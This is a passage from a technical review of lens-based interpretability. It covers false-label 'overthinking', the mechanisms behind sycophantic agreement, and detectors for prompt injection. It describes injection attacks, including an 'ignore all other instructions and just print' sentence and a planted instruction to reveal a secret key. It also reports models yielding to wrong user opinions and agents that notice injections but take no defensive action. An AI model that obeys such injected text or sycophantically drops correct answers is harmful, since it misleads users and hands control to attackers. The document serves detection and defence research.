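Every value is above 0.5, so the uncalibrated lens labels all ten reviews "Positive" and gets five right. The median is 0.75. Four of the five positive reviews are above it and four of the five negative ones are below it, so the calibrated accuracy is 80%.

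With k classes, the threshold for each label is the (k − 1)/k quantile of its probability instead of the median, so one input in k exceeds it. If the classes are balanced, each label is also correct for one input in k. The researchers therefore sampled the labels with equal frequency.

Calibration removes much of the lens's bias, since a constant preference for one word raises that word's threshold along with its readings. But it requires a whole dataset with known answers. With three or more classes, an input can also pass the threshold for two labels or for none, so calibrated accuracy doesn't correspond to one definite answer per question. Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers gave much noisier readings and sometimes did no better than guessing, but overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

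### Where the curves part

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same under correct and false demonstrations. Beyond some depth, it kept rising under correct demonstrations but fell under false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this depth the critical layer and locate it where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. For GPT-J it was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It was around layer 9 for Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 for Llama-2-7B.

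If the later layers cause the damage, a model should do better without them. The researchers tested this by reading the answer with the logit lens at a chosen layer, which leaves out the later ones. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over the datasets, in percent:

| Model | Last layer kept | False labels, full model | False labels, layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, layers removed |
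|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 32 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

GPT-J, the paper's main example, gains more than 10 points under false labels and loses only 1.5 under correct ones. The effect is much smaller in the other two models. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 could easily be noise.

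Llama-2-7B provides better evidence that the effect is general, because its layer 19 outperformed the full model on all 14 datasets. For the four Pythia models, an early layer outperformed the full model on 11 or 12 of 16 tasks, including two toy tasks. These comparisons depend on which layer is used, and for GPT-NeoX it was layer 27 in the count by dataset but layer 32 in the averages above. Choosing a layer after looking at the curves favors layers that did well by chance, so a new study should choose the layer on some datasets and test it on others.

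The prompt format also matters. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats with GPT-J on SST-2, a set of film reviews. With false labels, accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them. Four showed no such pattern, and the last did poorly even with correct labels.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens, which let them include models on which the logit lens fails. On SICK, an inference task with three possible answers, accuracy under false demonstrations peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B, then fell to chance (0.33) by the last layer. The peak is modest, but the tuned lens is trained to match the last layer's output, which makes it less likely to show an earlier layer favoring a different answer.

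The closest recent replication is by Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a variant of each with extra training to make its middle layers more usable for prediction. They report overthinking on all their tasks, including eight classification tasks with false demonstrations.

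### Heads that copy false labels

The attention in each layer consists of many units called heads. When Halawi and colleagues removed only the attention heads from GPT-J's late layers, accuracy under false labels rose to 47.6%, almost as high as when they removed those layers entirely. Removing only the small networks in those layers gave 38.0%, barely above the full model. Late attention therefore accounts for nearly all of GPT-J's overthinking.

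They then looked for the individual heads responsible, which they call false induction heads. Such a head attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, especially those of demonstrations in the same class as the new input, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to. If a prompt labels "tomato" and "garlic" as "sport" and then asks about "beet", the head attends to those two labels and promotes "sport".

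The first two properties combine into a prefix-matching score:

PM = (attention to labels of the same class) − (attention to labels of other classes) / (number of classes − 1)

Because of the division, a head that spreads its attention evenly over balanced classes scores zero. With three classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on same-class labels and a total of 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layer in the models for which the researchers plot them.

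To test whether these heads cause the errors, the researchers zeroed the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations, averaged over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy under correct demonstrations by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the five heads using only a toy task of sorting words into animals, plants and sports, so the same heads must contribute to copying in quite different tasks.

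The third property also held. On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

Removing the heads left most of the gap, and the effect was less reliable with other kinds of misleading prompts. When half the labels were correct, removing the heads closed only 15% of the gap on average and widened it by 20% on SICK. Halawi and colleagues point out that setting a head's output to zero may harm the model, because later layers normally receive outputs far from zero. Replacing each head's output with its average would disturb the model less.

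### Whether the middle layer "knows" the answer

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model given false demonstrations knows the right answer but outputs the wrong one. A simpler explanation is that the middle layers haven't used the demonstrations yet. The word "Positive" suits an enthusiastic review however the examples in the prompt are labeled, so decoding a layer that relies only on this association will give the correct answer. Accuracy falls once attention brings the false labels to the last token. If so, the model did not reject the false labels in the middle layers, because they had not yet influenced its prediction.

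Several results fit the simpler explanation. Accuracy before the critical layer is about the same with correct and false demonstrations, as expected if the labels have no influence there. The gap also appears when the lens starts to concentrate its probability on the permitted labels. Layers before that point may not yet represent which words count as answers.

A control experiment supports this. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", reading GPT-J's answer from an early layer no longer gave better accuracy than chance under incorrect demonstrations. They conclude that the meaning of the labels matters and that the model doesn't treat false labels as just new names for the classes. The control also suggests that the early layers' higher accuracy comes from what the model learned about the label words in training. Nothing outside the prompt connects "A" with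 praise, so a layer that hasn't used the demonstrations can't do better than chance.

The wrong answers also suggest that the model recognizes the correct class. To label a beet "sport" because the prompt labels other vegetables that way, it has to recognize that a beet is a vegetable. Following a consistent shift in labels can even be the right behavior. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scores the flipped label as correct in its label-flipping experiments, because they aim to measure how well models learn a new relationship from the prompt. A user who had deliberately redefined the labels would consider the middle layer's answer wrong.

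Two further measurements would help to distinguish between the explanations. The first is to compare the middle layer's answers question by question. If that layer hasn't used the labels, it should usually give the same answer to a question whether the labels are correct or false. Similar average accuracy doesn't establish this, because the layer could be right about different questions in the two conditions.

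The other is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run. The researcher takes the last token's hidden state from a run with correct demonstrations and inserts it at the same layer, before the curves diverge, into a run of the same question with false ones. If the output remains false, the false labels take effect later, as the simpler explanation predicts. If the output becomes correct, the false labels had already changed the hidden state in a way the lens didn't show. Removing heads can't distinguish these cases, because it shows which heads matter but not everything the hidden state contained beforehand.

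A stronger claim would be that the model recognizes the labels as false before it follows them. Testing this would require looking at the hidden states of the demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues hypothesize that these states encode whether a label is correct only after the critical layer.

### When a user's opinion overrides the answer

A user who writes "I believe the right answer is B" can also lead a model to miss a question it would otherwise get right. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Seven open models with up to eight billion parameters agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include some questions the models would have answered wrongly anyway.

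Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the four answer letters at each layer and computed a decision score for each letter, defined as its logit minus the lowest of the four, divided by the difference between the highest and the lowest. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in layers 1 to 10. When the prompt contained no user opinion, the correct answer's score then rose. When the user did give an opinion, the model shifted toward the user's answer between layers 16 and 19 and never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

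This differs from overthinking because the lens shows no switch. A rule based on an early lead by the correct answer would miss most such cases, because they would look the same as questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

The decision score can't distinguish a trivial preference from a strong one. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give the scores 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and so do logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11. The margin between two answers' logits shows how strong the preference is. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses tuned lenses on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 to measure the logit of the unbiased answer minus that of the sycophantic one at every layer.

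Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) combined the logit lens with patching in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, and their results show how much the lens can miss. They kept only science and medicine questions that the model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens gave each of the four answer letters a probability close to 0.25 through layer 16. After that, the probability rose sharply for the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and for the user's answer when it did.

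The researchers then took the last token's hidden state from the run without an opinion and inserted it into the run with one, one layer at a time. This began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. If the opinion had no effect before layer 17, inserting the state earlier should have changed nothing. For several layers, the hidden state therefore carried information from the opinion that affected the final answer but that the lens didn't show.

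As a control, they stated no opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which changed the letter of the correct answer. Patching between this run and the original had almost no effect before layer 17. The lens therefore correctly showed that the model had not yet selected an answer, but the opinion could already have had an influence. False demonstrations could also influence the model before it selects an answer, so the agreement between the early accuracy curves doesn't prove that the model isn't using the labels yet.

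Chen and colleagues traced the effect to a small group of attention heads in the layers before the answer appears. Removing a few of them eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the effect was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most influential early heads remained in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads do more than copy a letter. They also scored low on tests for typical induction heads, unlike the heads that copy false labels in GPT-J.

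When the user only asked "Are you sure?" instead of stating an opinion, the overlap fell to four heads out of ten, and several heads specific to this condition carried the original correct answer, apparently suppressing it. A detector developed on cases where the user states an opinion may therefore not work when the user only expresses doubt.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested passages that argue for a false answer on models from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. They reduced the hidden states to three dimensions and compared them just before and just after the most influential attention head in Llama-3. The states for the four answer options largely overlapped before the head and formed four separate groups after it. Successful persuasion moved a question from the correct answer's group to the false answer's group. This "jump", as they describe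 it, is a difference between two runs of the same question, one with a neutral sentence and one with the persuasive passage. It doesn't show that the model first chose the correct answer and then changed it within one run.

The studies of opinions and persuasion may have found no early lead because their answers were mostly the letters A to D, whose meaning depends on the prompt. Film reviews have answers such as "Positive", which a model can associate with the text directly. The early advantage in GPT-J also disappeared when the labels were letters. The tasks differ in other ways too, so a proper test of this explanation would state wrong opinions about questions with meaningful one-word answers.

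None of these studies covers a frontier model. The largest model in the work on false demonstrations is GPT-NeoX, from 2022, with 20 billion parameters. The newer studies use open models, mostly with seven to nine billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues note that they did not test larger ones. Halawi and colleagues found overthinking at every size of Pythia they tested, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about much larger models with different training. For closed models, only the developer or someone else with access to the hidden states can run the test.

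### From an average curve to a single input

An accuracy curve doesn't show how many answers switched from correct to false. GPT-J's accuracy under false labels was 47.7% at layer 16 and 37.4% at the end. The share of answers that switched could be anywhere from 10.3%, if no false answer became correct after layer 16, to 47.7%, if every answer that was correct at layer 16 became false.

The same calculation for correct demonstrations bounds how often harmless prompts produce harmful-looking switches. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.5%, so between 0% and 34.5% of the questions may have gone from correct to false. A detector could work well or be nearly useless depending on where the true values fall within these ranges, and finding them requires the individual trajectories.

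A detector also has less information than the experimenters did, because it doesn't have the true answer. It can detect that the leading answer changed, but the change may be a correction, which can happen on hard questions even when the demonstrations are good.

Wynn and colleagues offer a rule that works on individual inputs, but it is meant to limit damage rather than detect false demonstrations. Starting halfway through the model, the rule goes layer by layer and returns the first permitted answer whose probability exceeds a threshold. If none does, the model answers the question again without the demonstrations. They skip the first half because early layers often assign too much probability to wrong answers.

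The method chooses the threshold by comparing errors with and without the added context. A question scores +1 if the context turns a correct answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The threshold statistically guarantees that the average score stays below a chosen limit, as long as new inputs resemble the calibration data.

The guarantee covers the average over helpful and harmful contexts, so gains on one can offset losses on the other. For example, if 90% of contexts are helpful, they might raise accuracy by 10 points while the other 10% lower it by 60. The average loss would then be −0.09 + 0.06 = −0.03, which satisfies any positive limit despite the 60-point drop in harmful contexts. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strong guarantee for the worst prompts.

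Their results also show that falling back to the question alone is a poor sign that a passage is misleading. In a reading test with T5-Large, the rule fell back for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. It wasn't designed as a detector, and if used as one, it would miss 97% of the misleading passages.

A rule for detecting switches could instead work as follows:

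1. Fix the permitted answers with all their spellings, the lens, the token and a range of layers, using prompts that play no part in the later test.
2. Measure the lens's bias for each pair of answers at each layer with the neutral-prompt test described earlier, and subtract it from all later readings.
3. For a new prompt, let a be the model's final answer. For every other answer b, compute the corrected margin mₗ(b, a) by which b leads a at layer ℓ.
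4. Compute the score S, the largest lead that any other answer holds for two layers in a row.
5. Flag the prompt if S exceeds a threshold and the permitted answers together hold a reasonable share of the probability at those layers, for example 10%.

In symbols, the score is

S = max over b and ℓ of min(mₗ(b, a), mₗ₊₁(b, a))

Taking the smaller of two neighboring margins prevents a single odd reading from triggering the alarm. If the correct answer leads the model's false final answer by 0.9, 1.6, 0.4 and −0.8 at four successive layers, the smaller margins in the three neighboring pairs are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.8, so S is 0.9.

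Measuring the error rates requires two versions of each question, one with correct demonstrations and one with false ones. A switch occurs when the model answers correctly in the first version and falsely in the second, and the miss rate is the share of switches that the rule does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of prompts with correct demonstrations that the rule flags. A report should also state how often the rule flags prompts whose false demonstrations did not change the answer, because a user may want to know about those too.

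The researcher should set the threshold on one set of prompts and measure the error rates on another. With 1,000 prompts in the test set, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Since overthinking depends on the format and the task, the test set should include whole datasets and prompt formats that the researcher didn't use for tuning.

If switches are rare, most alarms can be false even when the rule's error rates are good. Suppose that the rule catches 60% of switches and raises a false alarm on 5% of other prompts, and that one prompt in 100 contains a switch. Of 10,000 prompts, it would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 495, so about one alarm in nine would be real.

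A classifier trained on the trajectories might do better than a hand-made score. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trains one to judge whether an answer is correct. Its features, computed at each layer and token from the logit lens and the tuned lens, include the entropy of the distribution (how spread out it is) and the rank of the word the model eventually produces. Training such a classifier requires answers labeled as correct or incorrect, so it loses one of the main advantages of a lens, which is that it works without labels. Outlier detection, which Belrose and colleagues used to detect prompt injections, needs only normal prompts.

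Any of these methods should have to outperform a simple check that needs no lens: asking the model the same question without the demonstrations and flagging the prompt if the answer changes. This check takes one extra run on a shorter prompt and also works on closed models. It will raise false alarms when good demonstrations correct a mistake, but so will the lens. The lens is more useful when removing the suspicious text would also remove information that the question depends on.

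## Flagging prompt injections from prediction trajectories

An attacker who plants a prompt injection wants the model to follow it instead of doing its intended task. Belrose and colleagues found that an injection can make the prediction trajectory so unusual that a standard outlier detector, fitted without any examples of attacks, flags the prompt. With the tuned lens, detection was nearly perfect on five of nine multiple-choice tasks. However, they tested only one attack string, and a simpler method that uses no lens did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. It is also unclear whether the detector would flag harmless text inserted in the same place.

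### The attack and the detection procedure

A prompt injection is direct when the user types the malicious instruction, and indirect when the attacker hides it in outside material, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool that the model calls. Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that models are vulnerable because trusted instructions and untrusted data reach them as one sequence of tokens and pass through the same layers, with nothing in the architecture to keep the two apart.

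Belrose and colleagues simulated the attack by adding one sentence to ordinary few-shot prompts. It told the model to ignore all other instructions and "just print" a particular answer, which they chose at random from the wrong options. Their detection procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on clean multiple-choice prompts, and use a lens to record the log-probability of every answer option after every layer, or the margin if there are only two.
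2. Write these numbers as a single list, always in the same order. For a model with 32 layers and questions with four options, the list has 128 entries.
3. Fit an outlier detector to the lists from some of the clean prompts.
4. Compute the list for each new prompt and let the detector score how unusual it is.
5. Calculate the AUROC on a test set that contains both attacked prompts and clean ones not used for fitting.

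Because the detector is fitted only on clean prompts, it can't become specialized in the wording of known attacks. But it measures only how much a trajectory differs from the clean ones, whatever the reason. *LogitTrace* (2025) uses the probabilities of digits across layers to detect benchmark questions that a model may have seen in training, so a memorized question could also look unusual to the detector.

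### How the two detectors work

Belrose and colleagues tried two standard detectors, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor. An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the others. To build one tree, the algorithm picks a random feature, such as the log-probability of option B at layer 12, and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It splits the sample at that value, then repeats the process on each part. Unusual points usually take fewer cuts to isolate than typical points because they have fewer close neighbors.

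The algorithm builds many trees and converts the average number of cuts for a point, E(h), into a score between 0 and 1. The formula, as *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) presents it, is

s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)), with c(n) = 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.577) − 2(n − 1)/n

where n is the number of points used for a tree and c(n) is the typical number of cuts. For 256 points, c(n) is 10.2. A trajectory that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, while one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

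The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's nearest neighbors. *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor* (2019) describes the score as the neighbors' average density divided by the point's own density. Suppose a new trajectory lies at an average distance of 2 from the nearest clean ones, which lie 0.5 from their own neighbors. If we simplify density to one divided by distance, the neighbors have a density of 2 and the new trajectory has a density of 0.5, so its score is 4, compared with about 1 for a normal point.

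The comparison is local, so a distance that is extreme within a tight cluster of clean prompts can be ordinary within a loose one. The results depend on how many neighbors the algorithm considers. The algorithm also has a setting for the share of points to flag, which moves the threshold but doesn't affect the AUROC.

The detectors have different weaknesses. The local outlier factor relies on distances, so a feature with a very large spread can dominate the others unless the researcher first rescales the features. An isolation forest splits the data on one feature at a time, so rescaling doesn't affect it. But all its splits fall within the range of the clean data, so it treats a value just outside that range the same as one far outside it.

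### Results on Pythia 12B

The table gives the AUROC for each combination of lens and detector. IF is the isolation forest, LOF is the local outlier factor, and SRM is the baseline without a lens. The last column shows how much the attack lowered the model's accuracy, or its F1 score for MC TACO.

| Task | Tuned lens, IF | Tuned lens, LOF | Logit lens, IF | Logit lens, LOF | SRM | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
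|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
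| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The five tasks at the top are classification tasks, such as deciding whether a passage supports a "yes" answer or whether two questions mean the same thing. ARC and SciQ ask science questions, and MC TACO tests common sense about time. The tuned lens with the local outlier factor detects injections essentially perfectly on the classification tasks but much less reliably on the others. On SciQ, an attacked prompt scores higher than a clean one only 64% of the time.

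The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens depends heavily on the detector. On BoolQ, the tuned lens scores 1.00 and the logit lens 0.61 with the local outlier factor, but the scores are 0.99 and 0.89 with the isolation forest. Differences in scale may explain part of this. Belrose and colleagues describe feeding the log-probabilities straight into the detectors, so if the logit lens's readings vary much more at some layers, those layers would dominate the distances that the local outlier factor uses. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because the isolation forest, which doesn't use distances, also did better with the tuned lens on seven of the nine tasks.

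### A baseline that needs no lens

The SRM, or simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, is computed directly from the hidden states at one layer. It builds on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which describes the hidden states of clean prompts by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new hidden state h, the squared distance is

D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This measures how far h is from the mean, relative to how much clean states vary in that direction. The simplified relative version, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts the value the formula would give if the hidden state's entries were uncorrelated. The difference depends mainly on whether the combination of entries is unusual.

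For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but only the second breaks the usual pattern of the two entries having similar values. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20. Without the correlation, both would be 2, so the SRM is −0.95 for the first and 18 for the second.

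Belrose and colleagues applied the SRM at the middle layer because Bai and colleagues had found that unusual inputs are easiest to detect there. The SRM reached an AUROC of 1.00 on six tasks. The tuned lens with the local outlier factor outperformed it only on ARC-Challenge, by 0.81 to 0.57.

On MC TACO, the SRM had a perfect score, while neither detector exceeded 0.74 with the tuned lens. The attack must therefore leave a clear trace in the middle layer's hidden state, but keeping only the log-probabilities of the answers removes much of it. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the SRM covers many dimensions of one layer and the trajectory covers a few dimensions of every layer.

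A person can inspect a lens trajectory to see which answer gained probability and at which layer, which the outlier score alone doesn't show. The SRM is a sensible first choice for anyone who only needs to flag injections.

### Replication on GPT-2 and Llama

Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, using the nine original tasks and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. They gave the models questions without demonstrations and inserted the attack just before the word "Answer:". Clean and attacked prompts therefore ended the same way, so the detector could not have been responding just to a different final word.

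They used the first token of each answer option, rescaled every feature, and fitted the detectors on half of the clean prompts. For most tasks they had 1,000 questions with the two smaller models but only 200 with the 70B model. The table gives the AUROC for the local outlier factor. The last column is calculated from their averages over the five classification tasks and over all ten tasks.

| Model | Lens | Five classification tasks | Other five tasks |
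|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.693 |
| GPT-2 Small | Low-rank tuned lens | 0.997 | 0.671 |
| GPT-2 Small | Full tuned lens | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3-8B | Logit lens | 0.995 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3-8B | Low-rank tuned lens | 0.997 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3-8B | Full tuned lens | 0.997 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Logit lens | 0.999 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Low-rank tuned lens | 0.997 | 0.781 |

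All lenses work about equally well on the classification tasks. This supports Pettyjohn and colleagues' suspicion that the large gap in the original study was specific to Pythia, although rescaling the features may also have helped the logit lens.

On the other tasks, the logit lens does better than the tuned lens with the 8B model and worse with the 70B model. With the 70B model, switching to the tuned lens raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80 on ARC-Easy and from 0.56 to 0.67 on SciQ. These figures are less certain than those for the smaller models, because the detector learned from only 100 clean prompts and, with four options and 80 layers, had at least 320 features. The detection experiments also used lenses from an earlier training schedule than most of the paper's other results. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared only lenses, so their replication doesn't show how the SRM would perform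 on these models.

Detection was weak on the science and logic questions with every lens, possibly because clean trajectories vary more on these questions than on classification tasks. A classification task uses the same few answer words in every prompt, so the log-probability of "yes" at layer 20 always means the same thing, and clean trajectories resemble one another. In ARC or SciQ, "option B" is a different word in each question, so clean trajectories vary widely and an attacked one may not stand out. This doesn't obviously explain the poor result for MC TACO on Pythia. One could test the idea by sorting each question's options by their final probability, which would give the features a more consistent meaning.

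### What the detector may be responding to

Belrose and colleagues observe that detection is nearly perfect where the attack drives accuracy well below chance, as it does on BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI and QQP. Two tasks are exceptions. On SST-2, the AUROC was 1.00 even though accuracy fell only to 49.1%, about chance for two options. On MC TACO, the trajectories were hard to tell apart even though the F1 score fell almost to zero.

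Pettyjohn and colleagues report that, across ten tasks, the attack switched the answer to the planted option in a median of 93% of examples for the 8B model and 100% for the 70B model. The rates could still be much lower on the four science and logic tasks, so these medians don't show that detection fails even where attacks succeed. Testing that requires separating attacked prompts by whether the model gave the planted answer, then comparing each group with the same clean prompts.

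The high AUROCs don't establish that the middle layers add anything, because a successful attack also changes the final output and the feature list includes the final layer. If the margins on clean inputs for a yes/no task usually lie between −3 and 3 and the attack pushes them to −9, the final-layer margin alone is enough to detect the attack. The published comparisons vary the lens and the detector but not the set of layers. Fitting the same detector to the last layer only, to all layers except the last, and to the full trajectory would test whether the middle layers help.

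A different kind of detector provides some evidence for using the middle layers. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on hidden states from clean and injected prompts, and the final layer did not perform best. They suggest that the final layer is too specialized in predicting the next token. But this result may not apply to trajectories of answer options, because the probability of an answer is itself a next-token prediction.

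Another possible explanation is that the attack always names one of the answer options. Models often repeat words from their input, so mentioning a wrong answer could raise its probability across many layers, whether or not the model follows the instruction. This is plausible because detection on the classification tasks was almost perfect even for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and was not trained to follow instructions.

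Zou and colleagues found the opposite. Their classifiers worked well on instruction-tuned models but did not work well at any layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that detection is closely related to a model's ability to recognize and follow instructions. If that is right, the trajectory detectors for Pythia and GPT-2 were probably detecting something simpler. However, the two experiments used different attacks and detectors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

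### Varied attacks and free-form answers

The original procedure uses a list of log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers, but a model summarizing an email has no such set. One could instead use features that don't need answer options, such as the entropy of the lens distribution. Gupta and Tembey used the Jacobian lens to look for words that suggest the model has detected an attack.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it were each tested on 2,000 indirect injections, with 1,000 harmless documents in the same template for comparison. The attacks varied widely. In one, the model had to translate a text while keeping a key secret, and the text contained an instruction to reveal the key in a single word. Another language model judged twice, separately, whether each response materially followed the injected instruction, and unclear cases were reviewed further.

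The researchers read up to four positions in the injected text, the start of the response and its first 20 tokens. At each position, they recorded how highly the Jacobian lens ranked "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud", "poison" and a larger set of related words. A logistic regression trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts combined these rankings into one score. Unlike an outlier detector, this method needs labeled attacks, and it can't give its full score until the model has begun to respond.

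They compared it with four detectors that don't use a lens:

- **Injection probe:** Zou and colleagues' classifier for whether the prompt contains an injection.
- **Exposure probe:** a classifier for whether an agent has just received an injection, from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*.
- **Attention score:** the share of attention that selected heads give to the untrusted text instead of the user's task.
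- **Role probe:** a measure of how much the untrusted text resembles a system message in the hidden states.

The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks, each compared with the same harmless documents:

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Injection probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
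| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention score | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

On Gemma, the Jacobian lens performed close to chance on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection produces strong signs of recognition but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one may influence the response without being recognized. The attention score does better on successful attacks, perhaps because the model has to draw on the injected text to obey it.

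A trajectory of answer options should behave more like the attention score, because it tracks what happens to the answer rather than whether words such as "injection" appear. No results split by outcome are available to confirm this. A lens can evidently track either, depending on which words the researcher chooses, so it makes little sense to ask how well "the lens" detects injections without specifying those words.

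To obtain more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions, which added text presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These account for 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks but only 53 of Qwen's 800. Some of the difference between successful and failed attacks on Gemma could therefore come from the added text. This is less of a problem for the Qwen results, which show the same ordering for every detector. Gupta and Tembey also adapted all five methods to a common format, so the figures can't be used to rank the original methods.

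### Agents that read tool results

Indirect injections are most dangerous for agents, because an agent that follows one may send an email or delete a file. Dong and colleagues train a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state just before the agent begins its next response. The probes predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, and on Qwen3-8B they reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on new data. Probes trained to predict whether the attack succeeded reached only 0.825 to 0.891.

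In 47.0% of the 634 turns where the exposure probe correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk at all.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation using probes on attention. Its detector identified injections with an AUROC of 1.000 across six models, but the detector's score predicted attack success with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained directly on attack success reached 0.953. A system that refused every prompt the detector flagged would refuse many tasks that the model would have completed safely.

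Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, edited the hidden states of agents. In controlled tests on Qwen, a signal that separated instructions from data became readable at an earlier point than the one where edits along its direction strongly changed which tool the model chose. On longer agent tasks, edits at the injected text or just before the agent's action reduced the success of attacks, but edits at random positions had little effect.

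These agent studies use trained probes or attention, not lens trajectories. They show that hidden states carry useful information about injections in realistic settings, but they don't show that this information remains when a lens reduces those states to probabilities over words.

### Would harmless text trigger the same alarm?

A detector tested only on attacked and untouched prompts may be responding to the presence of extra text rather than to the attack. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hidden-state probe for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The probe separated 20 injected cases from about 200 clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC for separating the injections from a scrambled control was 0.489, no better than guessing. Its average score was higher for the scrambled control (0.997) than for the injections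 (0.966).

The kind of added text matters as well as its length. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which examines detectors that read only the text of a prompt, surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or meaningless padding. For one detector, ProtectAI-v2, the document lowered the attack score and the padding raised it. A single control of equal length could therefore mislead.

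Harmless text can also share an attack's vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies gave an injection probability of 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. Lens-based detectors could have the same problem. For example, searching the Jacobian lens's readout for "injection" and "fraud" might flag an ordinary article about computer security.

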